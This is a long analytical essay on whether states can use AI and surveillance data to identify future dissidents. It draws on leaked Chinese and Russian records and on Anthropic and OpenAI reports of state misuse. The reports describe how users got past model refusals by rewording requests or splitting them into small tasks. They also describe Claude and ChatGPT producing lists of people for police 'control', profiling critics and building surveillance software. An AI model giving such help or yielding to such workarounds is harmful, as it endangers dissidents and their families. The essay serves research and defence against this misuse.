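Anastasopoulos and Lian also underestimate what better technology could do. They write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events", but the arithmetic depends on the error rate. If a single test wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless people instead of 1%, it would flag about 1,000 of them along with the 900 organisers, and its precision would be 47%. The government would still face a trade-off between the two kinds of error, but a much less severe one. It is unclear whether any system could become that accurate,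 since many future organisers have not yet decided to do anything.

### How much precision does a regime need?

Anastasopoulos and Lian also assume that false positives are a burden on the government. With the single test, officials would act against 112 people for every real organiser. Imprisoning everyone flagged would take more than 100,000 prison places, but refusing them passports would take only some paperwork. A nervous government might gladly refuse 112 passports to hinder one organiser. Between 1967 and 1974, the KGB gave warning talks to slightly more people than the test would flag. Some governments accept errors even when the measures are severe, as China's appears to have done in Xinjiang.

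Saunders and colleagues similarly argue that in ordinary policing, false positives are less of a problem when the police response is harmless and inexpensive, but can become "a huge problem" when it is invasive.

But mild measures may not achieve much. In Chicago, more contact with the police had no measurable effect on violence, and the KGB never showed that its warnings prevented anything. If refusing a passport stopped only one organiser in ten, the government would have to refuse about 1,100 passports to stop one organiser.

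Mild measures can also become harsher in practice. A National Academies presentation describes how the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, sent letters to people it had labelled prolific offenders and visited them. The police took little further action on average, but the *Tampa Bay Times* reported cases of intimidation and harassment.

The risk of backlash depends on how many harmless people the measures turn into opponents. In the example, the government wrongly flags 99,990 people. If its treatment of them led 1% to start organising, it would create about 1,000 organisers, more than the 900 it had found. Detaining people's relatives or searching their homes could easily have that effect, but quietly denying them promotion probably would not.

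The calibration dilemma is therefore most serious for governments that want to detain people based on a score, especially if they have limited prison space or worry about public anger. It is much weaker when the measures require few resources and are hard to notice. A government can also quietly restrict everyone flagged and detain only the few whom officers have investigated further. None of this makes the forecasts more accurate, and most of the people who lose a passport or a promotion would never have organised anything.

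### Citizens and officials respond

A test that works this year may work less well next year, because people learn what gets them into trouble. Anastasopoulos and Lian give the examples of using coded language, leaving phones at home and moving from public posts to private chats. Experienced activists probably adapt first. If half of the organisers the test would have caught learned to avoid it, it would find 450 organisers instead of 900 but would still wrongly flag 99,990 other people. Its precision would fall from 0.9% to about 0.4%.

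Opponents of the government who hide from the police by leaving their phones at home and never criticising it in public are also harder for possible allies to find. The test could therefore help to prevent a movement even as the test became less accurate.

Officials also have reasons to distort the figures. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that local officials may hide alerts when national leaders demand stability and exaggerate threats when those leaders demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software have an interest in overstating its reliability. False reports can become training data. If officers record everyone they visit as a confirmed threat, the next version of the software will learn to flag similar people, and its measured accuracy may rise even if it finds no more organisers.

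AI could reduce one part of this problem by letting the central government read citizens' posts without waiting for a local report. District officials would then find it harder to hide widespread anger about school heating. But the central government would still depend on local officers to find out whether Tomas was planning anything, and to act if he was. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI gives autocrats much greater powers of surveillance, but that they still need people to enforce their orders, and those people may shirk, disobey or defect. An officer with 112 people to visit for every real organiser might reasonably decide that most of the visits are a waste of time, and report visits that never took place.

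## What leaked records show about state systems

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in Xinjiang, north-west China, gathers data on residents and flags people for officials to investigate. It has sent them more names than they could properly check. From late 2016 the authorities used it in a crackdown on Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities, and estimates of the number of people in "political education" camps later reached one million. Most public knowledge of the platform comes from leaked files and a copy of the app that officials used.

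### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Human Rights Watch obtained the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a German security company, to reverse engineer it. Human Rights Watch published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The researchers had no password and never connected to the platform's servers, so they could see the app's instructions to officials but not how the central system selected people.

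The platform took in data from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations and devices that detect nearby phones. Officials collected much of the rest in person. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 people from government offices and state companies to visit households regularly. The app had fields for height, blood type, political affiliation, bank account and relatives. The platform linked everything to a national identity number, so officials rarely had the trouble identifying people that an investigator would have with Tomas's forum nickname.

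Officials could receive an alert about fairly ordinary events, such as when someone's phone or car dropped out of the records, someone other than a car's registered owner bought petrol for it, someone stayed abroad too long, or someone's relative got a new phone number. If a household used an unusual amount of electricity, the official saw the meter reading, visited the home and chose an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances, renovation or "no explanation". The official then recorded whether the police should investigate further. At checkpoints, the app could instead display instructions to hold someone for questioning or arrest them immediately.

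Human Rights Watch (2020) later analysed a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 Uyghurs from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had apparently flagged and officials had then sent to camps. Each entry gives a short reason, and for most people it was their relatives, their phone contacts or the people they travelled with. One woman, whom the researchers call Ms. T, had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. When the researchers rang the number, her sister answered. Officials detained others for studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off a phone, failing to pay rent on land or just being young and "untrustworthy".

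Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about 10% of the detentions, but did not accuse any of these people of committing or planning violence. About four in five of them were listed because of a relative. Officials accused the rest, roughly 40 people or 2% of the list, of downloading or sharing forbidden material themselves.

Police and other officials decided whom to detain, without a prosecutor or a court. One official told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that at first the local police detained anyone an official had marked as suspicious. Then local offices received arrest quotas, and officials began picking up drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours, and accusing them of extremism. The NKVD's quotas had similar effects in 1937. Later the official and other colleagues got tired of the work and rarely marked anyone as suspicious. If the platform had lost track of a villager,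 they would ask whether he had been working in the fields and, if he said yes, record that everything was fine. The consequences of an alert therefore depended a great deal on when it arrived.

### One week of detentions

In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the China Cables, a set of secret Chinese documents from 2017. One bulletin reports that in about a week that June, the platform produced the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons" in southern Xinjiang. The Irish Times' *China Cables*, by one of the newspapers that worked on the leak, gives the fullest account of what happened to them:

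| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Not included in these figures | 419 | 2% |

Officials therefore detained about two-thirds of the people on the list within days, and the wording of the fourth category suggests they meant to detain most of the others. ICIJ reports that officials could not find some people, and that others had died and somebody else was using their identity cards. The officials checking the names seem to have cleared very few people, at least that week.

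These figures show how often officials acted on a flag. The 67% does not measure how often the platform's flags were right, because nobody established that the detainees would have attacked anyone or organised anything. At that week's rate, officials would have sent about 816,000 people to camps in a year. That is compatible with outside estimates of up to a million detainees, although the week may not have been typical.

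Another bulletin, on the app Zapya, gives a better idea of the error rate. Zapya shares files between nearby phones, and the authorities feared people were using it to pass on religious and political material. They counted 1,869,100 Uyghur users over about a year and told local officials to screen them. By the authorities' own count, 32 of these users, or about one in 58,000, had joined terrorist organisations, so police who treated having the app as a sign of terrorism would have been wrong almost every time.

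The Chinese government told the Guardian that the documents were "pure fabrication and fake news". Its embassy in London said that Xinjiang had no detention camps, only vocational training centres that prevented terrorism, and that trainees could go home regularly. It also said that thousands of attacks had taken place between the 1990s and 2016, but none in the three years since the government took these measures.

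The denial of the camps is hard to believe because satellite images, procurement records and former detainees had already revealed a network of guarded sites. Xinjiang had suffered violence, including riots in 2009 that killed nearly 200 people. But the absence of attacks doesn't show that the platform worked, just as Andropov's figures didn't show that the KGB's warnings worked. Detaining hundreds of thousands of people might prevent attacks even if officials had chosen them at random.

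### Simple rules or learned predictions

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, the state-owned military contractor that built the platform, announced in March 2016 that it would collect information on everyday behaviour and flag unusual activity to predict terrorism. This could work in two ways. Officials could write rules in advance, such as "if the driver is not the registered owner, investigate", or engineers could give a computer many past cases and have it learn which combinations of behaviour tended to come before an attack. The second method needs reliable examples of attackers, and there were few.

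Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform appeared to work through simple conditional rules and might be less sophisticated than the authorities had advertised. But James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents who examined the leak for ICIJ, described it as a machine-learning system that replaced human judgement with artificial intelligence.

Human Rights Watch's account fits the evidence better. Its researchers had the app's code, and nearly every reason in the Aksu spreadsheet could have come from a simple rule or an official's opinion. Machine learning did help with narrower tasks, such as recognising faces at checkpoints. The central system might also have given people a risk score that the app did not display, and Human Rights Watch says it does not know how far that system used more advanced methods. The claim in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* that interventions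 sometimes rested on probabilistic results could therefore be true.

The platform also mostly tracked whom people knew, where they went and which apps they had, and made little use of what they thought about the government. It is therefore strong evidence that a state willing to detain harmless people can carry out preventive repression on a huge scale with crude rules, but much weaker evidence that a state can pick out future organisers from their writing.

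Later documents show the authorities also using the data to vet applicants for police jobs and to choose "politically reliable" workers to send to factories elsewhere in China. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that the same contractor built a similar system in Yinchuan for about $43 million. Yinchuan is the capital of Ningxia, the region with China's highest concentration of Hui, another Muslim minority. It is unclear how the authorities there use the system.

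### Geedge Networks

The leaked files of Geedge Networks, which became public in September 2025, give a rare view of Chinese engineers at work. The company dates from 2018, and its chief scientist is Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. Many of its engineers came from a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, according to Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak*. Journalists and researchers from groups including Amnesty International spent almost a year studying about 100,000 documents, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025).

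Most of Geedge's business is monitoring and blocking internet traffic. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, describes a device called the Tiangou Secure Gateway, which a telecoms operator can install to scan or block almost all of a country's traffic. Additional software lets security agencies look up people who use virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide the websites a person visits.

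Geedge tested its monitoring on real traffic in Xinjiang in 2022 and 2023. *Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026) analysed Geedge's weekly reports on two of the region's three main internet providers for the first seven months of 2023. Foreign traffic made up just over 4% of the total. Google, which China blocks, had about 48,000 users on an average day, but they exchanged so little data that most of their attempts to connect probably failed.

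These reports show that Geedge could see which foreign services people were contacting and could separate traffic by internet address. One address used 1.3 gigabytes on Google in a week. But the reports summarise traffic and do not rank anyone by political risk. Addresses also do not match people one to one, since somebody may use one address at home and another at work. Batke and Edelson point out that an illegal VPN would have hidden a user's destination from Geedge, so the most careful users would have been the hardest to watch.

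Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University examined minutes and progress reports from Geedge's research teams. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the teams were exploring how language models could combine intercepted data, including people's locations, social ties and browsing. The teams also discussed linking a person's physical movements to their online activity in real time. They aimed to build profiles of people the company called "harmful" and anticipate what those people might do next, and with whom.

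This is the closest any of these leaks comes to early identification with language models, but it is a research project, and Benson and Goldstein do not report that Geedge finished it, tested its accuracy or gave it to a police force. They are not entirely consistent about what the system can do. They describe a monitoring architecture that combines traffic, location and social connections in "a single profile for each citizen". Combining a person's records is much easier than predicting what that person will do, and they write elsewhere that the system's current capabilities are unclear and its predictions may be weaker than its designers hope.

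According to a Privacy Guides forum thread with the same title, *Geedge & MESA Leak*, the gateway can also give each subscriber a "reputation score" based on online activity and how much personal information the system holds. The claim comes from a reader's brief notes on the files. Even if it is right, the score might only help an operator decide whom to block.

Geedge has also sold its technology abroad. Wu lists Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and a fifth country not named in the documents. Some of these projects were pilots and others were full deployments. Geedge exported filtering and monitoring tools, and there is no sign that it sold the experimental profiling software. But the Jamestown Foundation notes that governments already using the platform can receive new features, so adding a profiling tool later might not require new equipment. InterSecLab, a research group that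 led much of the work on the leak, argues that Chinese companies also learn from these foreign deployments. Benson and Goldstein worry that Chinese-built systems could give China secret access to other countries' data, though they say the Geedge documents do not show this.

### Did chip controls slow the work?

Training and running large AI models requires specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), and the best ones come from American companies such as Nvidia. The United States banned exports of the most powerful GPUs to China in October 2022. Nvidia then sold China slower versions, including the A800, until the US government restricted those too in October 2023.

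Benson and Goldstein argue that these controls held Geedge back. In 2024 its researchers discussed "GPU limitations". Afterwards they moved towards knowledge graphs, an older technique that stores facts as a network of links. One link might record that a phone belongs to a certain man, and another that he shares a flat with a woman who uses a VPN. A program can follow such links without much computing power, but it will not detect a change of tone over a year of someone's posts. The team also looked for ways to get more out of its A800s by fine-tuning a model, which means giving an existing model extra training, in two stages.

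The argument has some force. Engineers wrote these notes for colleagues and had little reason to exaggerate a shortage for American readers. The change of method also came soon after the tighter controls. If Geedge wanted to use large models to keep updating profiles of millions of people, a lack of chips would have been a serious obstacle.

But the timing does not prove that the controls caused the change. Knowledge graphs are well suited to recording who knows whom, so the team might have adopted them anyway. Benson and Goldstein also describe a surge in Chinese demand for chips in the same period, as Alibaba, Tencent and many start-ups trained their own models. A small surveillance company might have struggled to compete with them for chips even without the controls, though probably less. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know what the team had planned before October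 2023, or how a similar company with plenty of chips fared.

One company's research notes are also weak evidence for the claim that chip controls "were quietly suffocating Beijing's surveillance ambitions". The platform in Xinjiang relied mainly on databases, cameras and simple rules, and the authorities had used it to send thousands of people to camps years before the United States restricted these chips. Political inference does not always need a large model either, since the small Llama model did nearly as well as GPT-4o on some of Lee and colleagues' tests. A government would need far fewer chips to screen the posts of 100,000 known petitioners than to model everybody continuously.

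Companies can also evade the controls. According to Greg Thomas, whose firm ChainSentry monitors the grey market in semiconductors, the controls have created an artificial scarcity and made advanced chips almost irresistible to smugglers (Fortune, 2026). The United States has since allowed some vetted Chinese customers to buy the more powerful Nvidia H200, although Beijing blocked the orders, partly to encourage Chinese chipmakers. Benson and Goldstein reply that chips bought for ordinary business can free up others for surveillance. They accept that denying China GPUs is not a permanent solution, but argue that a delay would give democracies time to prepare.

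The controls probably slowed Geedge's work with large models, but how long the delay lasted is unknown. There is little reason to think the controls would prevent a state from using smaller models to search for dissidents among people it already watches.

### GoLaxy's profiles

GoLaxy, another Beijing company with ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also profiles individuals, but for a different purpose. Benson and Goldstein's team, which disclosed a set of the company's internal documents in August 2025, says GoLaxy collects social media data on targeted users, builds profiles of them and then uses AI-generated personas to engage and manipulate them. *The GoLaxy Documents*, Goldstein and Benson's Vanderbilt archive of the files, calls these "precision profiles". Their 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, *What Beijing Calls Open, Washington Should Call an Operation*, describes the company's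 system as a machine for shaping opinion abroad.

To persuade Tomas, GoLaxy would need to know which arguments might appeal to him, but not his legal name. Being wrong about him would do the company little harm, since an unconvincing message is easy to ignore. A secret police force would have to work out who he was and whether he might organise others. Both tasks begin with collecting posts and inferring opinions, so an agency could reuse GoLaxy's methods to look for dissidents, though the available accounts do not show that any agency has.

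GoLaxy says it has worked for Chinese intelligence and military institutions. That may be true, but a company seeking government contracts has reason to emphasise such clients.

### Russia's unfinished PAUK

Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) planned a more modest tool, but it failed. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) describes documents that hackers took in December 2025 from Micord, a small technology company in Kazan. Micord had been building a system called PAUK ("spider") for the FSB's Second Service, which is responsible for counter-terrorism and protecting the constitutional order. Earlier investigations have linked the unit to the surveillance of opposition figures and activists.

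PAUK was mainly supposed to help officers write daily briefings for the FSB's leaders. Software would collect reports from selected news sites and Telegram channels, and officers would then edit, rate and categorise them. In a closed part of the system, they could store these reports alongside material from restricted sources and search everything by questioning a chatbot. Its answers could include a person's full name, date of birth, phone number and car registration. An FSB official expected 30 users at first and perhaps 400 later.

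The FSB gave Micord its news briefings from January 2024 to June 2025 so that the company could train and test the system. Journalists at IStories, a Russian investigative outlet, analysed nearly 5,000 items from the briefings and found that more than 550 came from independent Russian media. In the first half of 2025, one item in six came from Activatica, a site that covers civic activism. One briefing covered a protest over utility prices in Ufa, a campaign against a packaging plant in Moscow and demonstrations about moving an ambulance station in the Arkhangelsk region.

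The FSB was therefore interested in local complaints much like Tomas's, but mostly after people had done something a journalist thought worth reporting. Tomas would have shown up in PAUK only if he had appeared in one of the chosen sources, and the documents describe no feature that predicts what a person will do. PAUK's main value would have been speed, because an officer who read about a protest could have asked for the organiser's phone number in the same window. That would have helped the FSB repress people after a protest and perhaps prevent the next one.

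Micord planned to use Llama 2, an open-weight model that the American company Meta released in 2023, so it would not have needed an account with an AI company. It stopped work on PAUK in autumn 2025 without delivering a working system, and one employee wrote "Goodbye, project" in the company's task tracker. It is not clear whether Micord stopped because of money, technical trouble or something else, so the failure does not show that the task was too hard.

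### Planned, built, used and shown to work

The four organisations got very different distances with their plans:

| System | What its makers planned | What they built | Evidence of use | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang's IJOP | Predicting terrorism from everyday behaviour | A large database, an app and automatic alerts | Officials detained thousands of people in one week | None that it identified future attackers or organisers |
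| Geedge's traffic monitoring | Watching and blocking internet traffic | A commercial product | Xinjiang and several foreign countries | It could measure traffic to particular services |
| Geedge's profiling | Anticipating what "harmful" people would do | Research up to 2024 | None | None |
| GoLaxy | Profiling and influencing social media users | Profiles and AI personas | Internal files describe it | No measured effect on anyone's opinions |
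| PAUK | A chatbot for news and restricted data | An unfinished system | None | None |

The least sophisticated method, used in Xinjiang, did by far the most harm. The authorities there had officials in every village, enough camp space for the people they detained, and no courts to stop them. Geedge's researchers had a more advanced idea, but there is no evidence that anyone was detained because of it.

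Language models could still matter. A government with Xinjiang's camps and better software might detain fewer harmless people, or look for political opinions that its old rules could not detect. But no leaked record so far shows a state using a language model to find somebody like Tomas and then acting on the result.

### How far to trust a leak

Researchers can often check that a leaked document is genuine. Members of Uyghur communities abroad recognised 18 people named in the Aksu spreadsheet as immediate relatives. Human Rights Watch also found 14 of the spreadsheet's 27 Chinese mobile numbers on the messaging app WeChat, in most cases with photographs, names or locations that pointed to Uyghurs from Aksu. The check on the China Cables was mainly of language and format. Mulvenon said that they matched all the classified Chinese templates he had seen. This is useful evidence, but a skilled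 forger could fake it more easily than confirmation from relatives.

Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026), in *Geedge Cases*, compared the Geedge files with real censorship. They extracted nearly seven million web domains from the leak and tested them from five locations. About 319,000 were blocked, and 94% of those were missing from the two lists that censorship researchers use most. A forger would have struggled to assemble such a collection. The test supports the authenticity of the leak as a whole, but it cannot confirm what any particular set of minutes records about profiling.

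A genuine document can still contain exaggerations. Brochures are meant to impress customers, and progress reports may be written to impress managers. Complaints about missing chips or cancelled projects are usually more believable, because they make their writers look worse. The contractor in Xinjiang advertised prediction, and outsiders might have believed it if they hadn't seen the app's code, which mostly contained simple rules.

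The biggest gap in the leaked records is data on outcomes. To measure the Xinjiang platform's accuracy, a researcher would need to know what people it flagged did when officials left them alone. The 5,508 people whom officials were "temporarily unable" to detain are a poor comparison group for those in the camps, because some were missing and others dead. Nobody outside the government knows what happened to the rest. Recall, the share of dissidents the platform identified, is just as hard to measure because the files do not list those it missed.

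Leaks are also a haphazard sample. Hackers could get into Micord, but a ministry with better security may have a working system that outsiders don't know about. Leaks may overrepresent either abandoned projects or successful ones. The files are also old by AI standards. Geedge's notes on profiling end in 2024, and PAUK's designers chose a model from 2023, so neither leak shows what an agency could do with the much stronger open-weight models now available.

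## What AI companies report about state users

AI companies can examine how people use their services, so their evidence is newer than most of the leaked files. Anthropic and OpenAI look for state users who break their rules, then ban the accounts and publish some of the cases.

Anthropic devoted a chapter of its September 2026 report to surveillance. It covers operations that the company found between January and July of that year, mostly by users linked to China, Iran and Mali. To tell whether any of them amounted to early identification, it helps to know what Claude did and whether the people under surveillance had already organised or spoken out:

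| Operation | Claude's main work | People under surveillance | Already organised or outspoken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-linked accounts, China | Assigning police measures to named people; writing reports | Ten private citizens; exiled activists | The exiles had; the ten probably had not organised |
| S2T, a surveillance company | Estimating people's politics from their posts | Social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Mostly unknown |
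| Two security units, Iran | Analysing tweets; writing software | 39 opposition accounts; thousands of other Iranians | The 39 had; the others are unknown |
| Religious-affairs desk, China | Translating and summarising | Church leaders, Tibetan exiles, Falun Gong | Mostly yes |
| Briefing service, China | Summarising articles and scoring their sensitivity | Activists, minorities, foreign media | Mostly yes |
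| Lakana 360, Mali | Writing software | Almost anyone with a mobile phone | Mostly no |

### Ten people marked for "control"

The Chinese police-linked accounts came closest to identifying people early. One belonged to someone at a police academy, whom Anthropic calls a student in one place and an academic in another. This user asked Claude to process a weekly report on stability maintenance, and Claude refused. When the user reworded the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for what Chinese security agencies call "control". The measures included stopping people from petitioning (taking a complaint to higher authorities), summoning them for coercive talks, and monitoring their movements and messages.

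Claude assessed individuals here by matching them to police measures, but it probably didn't find them. The user had started with a stability maintenance report, so the names most likely came from police files. Some of the ten people may already have complained to officials.

The case still fits the definition of preventive repression. Anthropic reports that the users in this group of accounts identified likely petitioners so that officials could intercept them beforehand. If Tomas decided to take his complaint about the school heating to the capital, he would be the kind of person they wanted to stop. The guidance about the ten may have been an exercise, since it came from a police academy, and there is no evidence that the police acted on it.

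Two government offices used other accounts in the group. A city's cyber police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate its daily reports on sensitive incidents. A local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the same. The people the bureau was watching had already organised in public, and it also asked for the assembly point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

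### Estimating people's politics from their posts

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that had used Claude for political inference much like that in the controlled tests. The user worked for, or on behalf of, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells intelligence software. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time, and Claude estimated the writers' location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating for each estimate. The platform sorted people in the diaspora into supporters and opponents of the government.

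This method could label somebody like Tomas, who has never joined anything. But nobody seems to have checked the labels against people's real views, and Ibrahim and Zaki's test showed that the confidence ratings can't replace that check.

The platform was still a pilot. Its briefings for officials broke opinion down by nationality and suggested counterarguments, so its customers may have wanted to measure and influence public opinion more than to arrest anyone. A 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described how S2T's products could then be used to infiltrate private chat groups and break into phones. Anthropic found no evidence that this user had done either to real targets.

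### Iran's 39 accounts

Anthropic also banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it links, with high confidence, to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit used Claude in a social-network analysis of 155,216 tweets, which produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. At ten seconds a tweet, one person working full-time could have read them all in about 11 weeks, so AI greatly sped up a job that was already possible.

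Claude helped decide which accounts mattered, but only among people whose opposition was already public. This kind of analysis can identify the prominent people in a network of critics. It would miss an opponent who never posts, and it would probably rank someone with a dozen followers as unimportant.

The units' other work was a greater danger to ordinary Iranians. The unit that analysed the tweets claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in one year. The other unit, based in Qom, mainly used Claude to write software, including tools for identifying the people behind phone numbers and messaging accounts. Both units fed a central system called Arman, in which each person's file had space for their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and a tab labelled "action". Anthropic does not report what actions followed, but the software could help officials identify people who rely on nicknames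 for protection when they criticise the government.

### Dossiers and briefings

The religious-affairs desk in China mainly used Claude to translate material from several languages and compile it into Chinese-language dossiers that followed the office's templates. Each dossier listed the person's activities related to China, any scandals and any "grab handles", meaning ways to pressure them. The subjects included Catholic cardinals, leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church and members of the Tibetan administration in exile. Most were prominent in established organisations, but some were private citizens, and one taught at a college linked to Falun Gong.

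According to Anthropic's overview, this unit shrank from many teams to a single office. The detailed account is more cautious, describing one operator doing work that would otherwise need a team and giving no earlier staff numbers. The saving in labour is plausible, but the case does not show how many analysts, if any, lost their jobs.

The Chinese briefing service worked on a smaller scale, processing 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day. Claude scored each article by political sensitivity, rewrote it in official terminology and put it into a briefing for officials. Some briefings recommended action that only a state could take. Anthropic believes, with medium confidence, that the user was a contractor with government clients. One person could read 30 articles a day, so Claude probably helped mainly by translating and formatting them.

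The score applied to articles and posts, not directly to their authors. Anthropic's overview blurs this by saying in one sentence that users in China had Claude score content and flag possible targets for "control". Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* then described a single process, in which the Chinese government scored posts and picked targets from the results. In the detailed accounts, the contractor scored the content and the user at the police academy got the list of ten people. Anthropic reports no case in which a post's score led to its author being put on a list.

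### A system for a whole country

In Mali, Claude wrote software for a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The user was probably a single consultant in the capital, Bamako, working with the state intelligence service. The system, called Lakana 360, collects calls and texts, recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards and flags those who use encryption. A language model can then write a dossier on the owner of any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant removed that check from the dossier tool.

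Anthropic makes clear that Claude only designed and wrote the software and that the finished system uses a model on local computers, although at one point Anthropic writes that the consultant directed Claude to generate dossiers. Claude therefore did not judge anyone in Mali, but it built a tool that could let another model summarise almost anyone's life.

Most of the people Lakana 360 covers have never organised anything. However, an officer has to enter a phone number to get a dossier, so this part of the system works best against somebody already under suspicion. Another feature tries to infer secret meetings, which could expose a group as it forms. Malian security forces have detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists, but Anthropic does not connect any of those cases to Lakana 360.

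### Plans that users brought to ChatGPT

In October 2025 OpenAI published several Chinese cases in which users mostly asked for help with plans and paperwork. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes one user, probably connected to a government entity, who wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare travel bookings with police records and warn officials when people it classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were travelling. The proposal did not define "high-risk".

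The proposed system would have been preventive, covering people who had never protested. But it resembles the platform in Xinjiang more than a system that reads people's opinions, because it would have listed people based on their ethnicity and police record, whatever they thought of the government. ChatGPT helped write the proposal but was not used to assess anyone. OpenAI could not find out whether anyone had built the system.

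Another user asked for promotional material and project plans for a tool that would search social media for extremist speech and for political, ethnic and religious content. A third asked ChatGPT who had organised a petition in Mongolia, and it returned only public information, which did not include the organisers' names. OpenAI calls these cases a "limited snapshot" and thinks they reflect individual employees trying out ChatGPT rather than institutions adopting it.

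A case from June 2026 is closer to automated monitoring of individuals. Users whose vocabulary suggested links to China's public security system asked ChatGPT to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse them and send risk alerts. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. The police would already have had a list of key persons, so the system would have helped them watch known suspects rather than find new ones.

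### Exiles and their families

Many of the people in these reports live abroad. When a state uses digital technology to silence critics in other countries, researchers call it digital transnational repression. The state's agents usually can't arrest an exile, so they often pressure relatives at home. CIVICUS Lens' *Transnational repression* cites ICIJ interviews with 105 Chinese exiles. Half said the authorities had interrogated or intimidated their relatives in China, often within hours of a protest abroad.

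In one of Anthropic's cases, AI helped a user find this kind of leverage. The user, whom Anthropic believes, with low confidence, to be a contractor for Chinese state security, had collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups to recruit informants who could report on Uyghur units in the Syrian army. Claude picked out people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned, and the user looked especially for those with relatives still in Xinjiang. Claude then wrote to possible recruits in Syrian Arabic, which the user did not speak, and translated their replies. It judged individuals on how easy they might be to recruit rather than on whether they might start a protest.

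OpenAI's largest case of this kind involved a user associated with Chinese law enforcement, who mainly used ChatGPT to polish reports on what they called "cyber special operations". *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, OpenAI's February 2026 report, describes operators who claimed to have spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, and others who claimed to have posed as American immigration officials and warned a dissident in the United States that their public statements had broken the law. Inside China, officers could make false accusations to a critic's employer or landlord, much as the Stasi did in its *Zersetzung* campaigns.

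The user had ChatGPT only edit text about these operations, and most of the known targets were already outspoken. According to the user's reports, the teams did use AI to monitor and profile people, but mostly open-weight models running on their own computers.

The user also reported that some dissidents had posted less or given up. OpenAI could not verify most of this, and the user may have exaggerated to impress superiors. But investigators found matching material online, and Voice of America had reported the fake obituaries in 2023. Other results in the user's reports were poor. Of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 got over 300 shares or comments.

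In October 2026, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen of the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance, analysed Anthropic's cases in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026). They urged AI companies to do more to stop transnational repression. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of their commentary, lists four changes they see in the cases. First, AI replaces some of the linguists, analysts and programmers once needed for this work. Second, it turns scattered public posts into reports on people's relationships, politics, location and weaknesses. Third, a few employees can supervise routine, partly automated monitoring. Fourth, the results can support physical surveillance, coercion and the recruitment of informants.

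The researchers also note that Anthropic did not show that any of this reconnaissance had led to a physical attack. Their commentary helps interpret the cases but cannot independently confirm them, because every case in it comes from Anthropic's report.

### Uneven refusals

Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in the Chinese police cases. Claude refused one request until the user reworded it, and in another case it helped over many sessions without objecting. It refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but often agreed to write surveillance software for them. A different Iranian user was writing malware to use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of this user's openly malicious requests, but the user was more successful after splitting the work into smaller tasks.

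The models were better at refusing when the user stated the purpose. A request to translate a news article or fix a database could come from a newspaper or a shop, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless to most people. Pundyk and colleagues suggest that companies should instead look for combinations of activities, such as one user monitoring a community, locating its members, looking for their weaknesses and inferring their politics. This would probably catch more state users than searching for suspicious words, but companies would have to examine each user's work across many conversations, which is also a form of monitoring.

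ChatGPT doesn't always refuse a request that states its purpose openly. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, published in October 2026, Ayana Hussain and Nicholas Vincent sent it 110 requests for help with surveillance. It gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 requests in plain language and 40 of the 55 worded to get around its safeguards. It helped with 12 of the 17 requests about targeting individuals and 11 of the 16 about inferring private details such as political beliefs. Some answers began with a refusal but then described the method.

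These figures do not measure how often ChatGPT helps real users with surveillance. Hussain and Vincent developed their requests through trial runs on ChatGPT and warn that the set is not representative. Many requests were about cameras or other equipment, and the plain-language ones mostly asked for a single paragraph. Nobody tested whether the advice would work. A paragraph about profiling is also much less useful to an intelligence service than the software Claude wrote in Mali. But the study shows that somebody with no technical skill could get such advice from a free chatbot in the spring of 2026.

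### Bans and open-weight models

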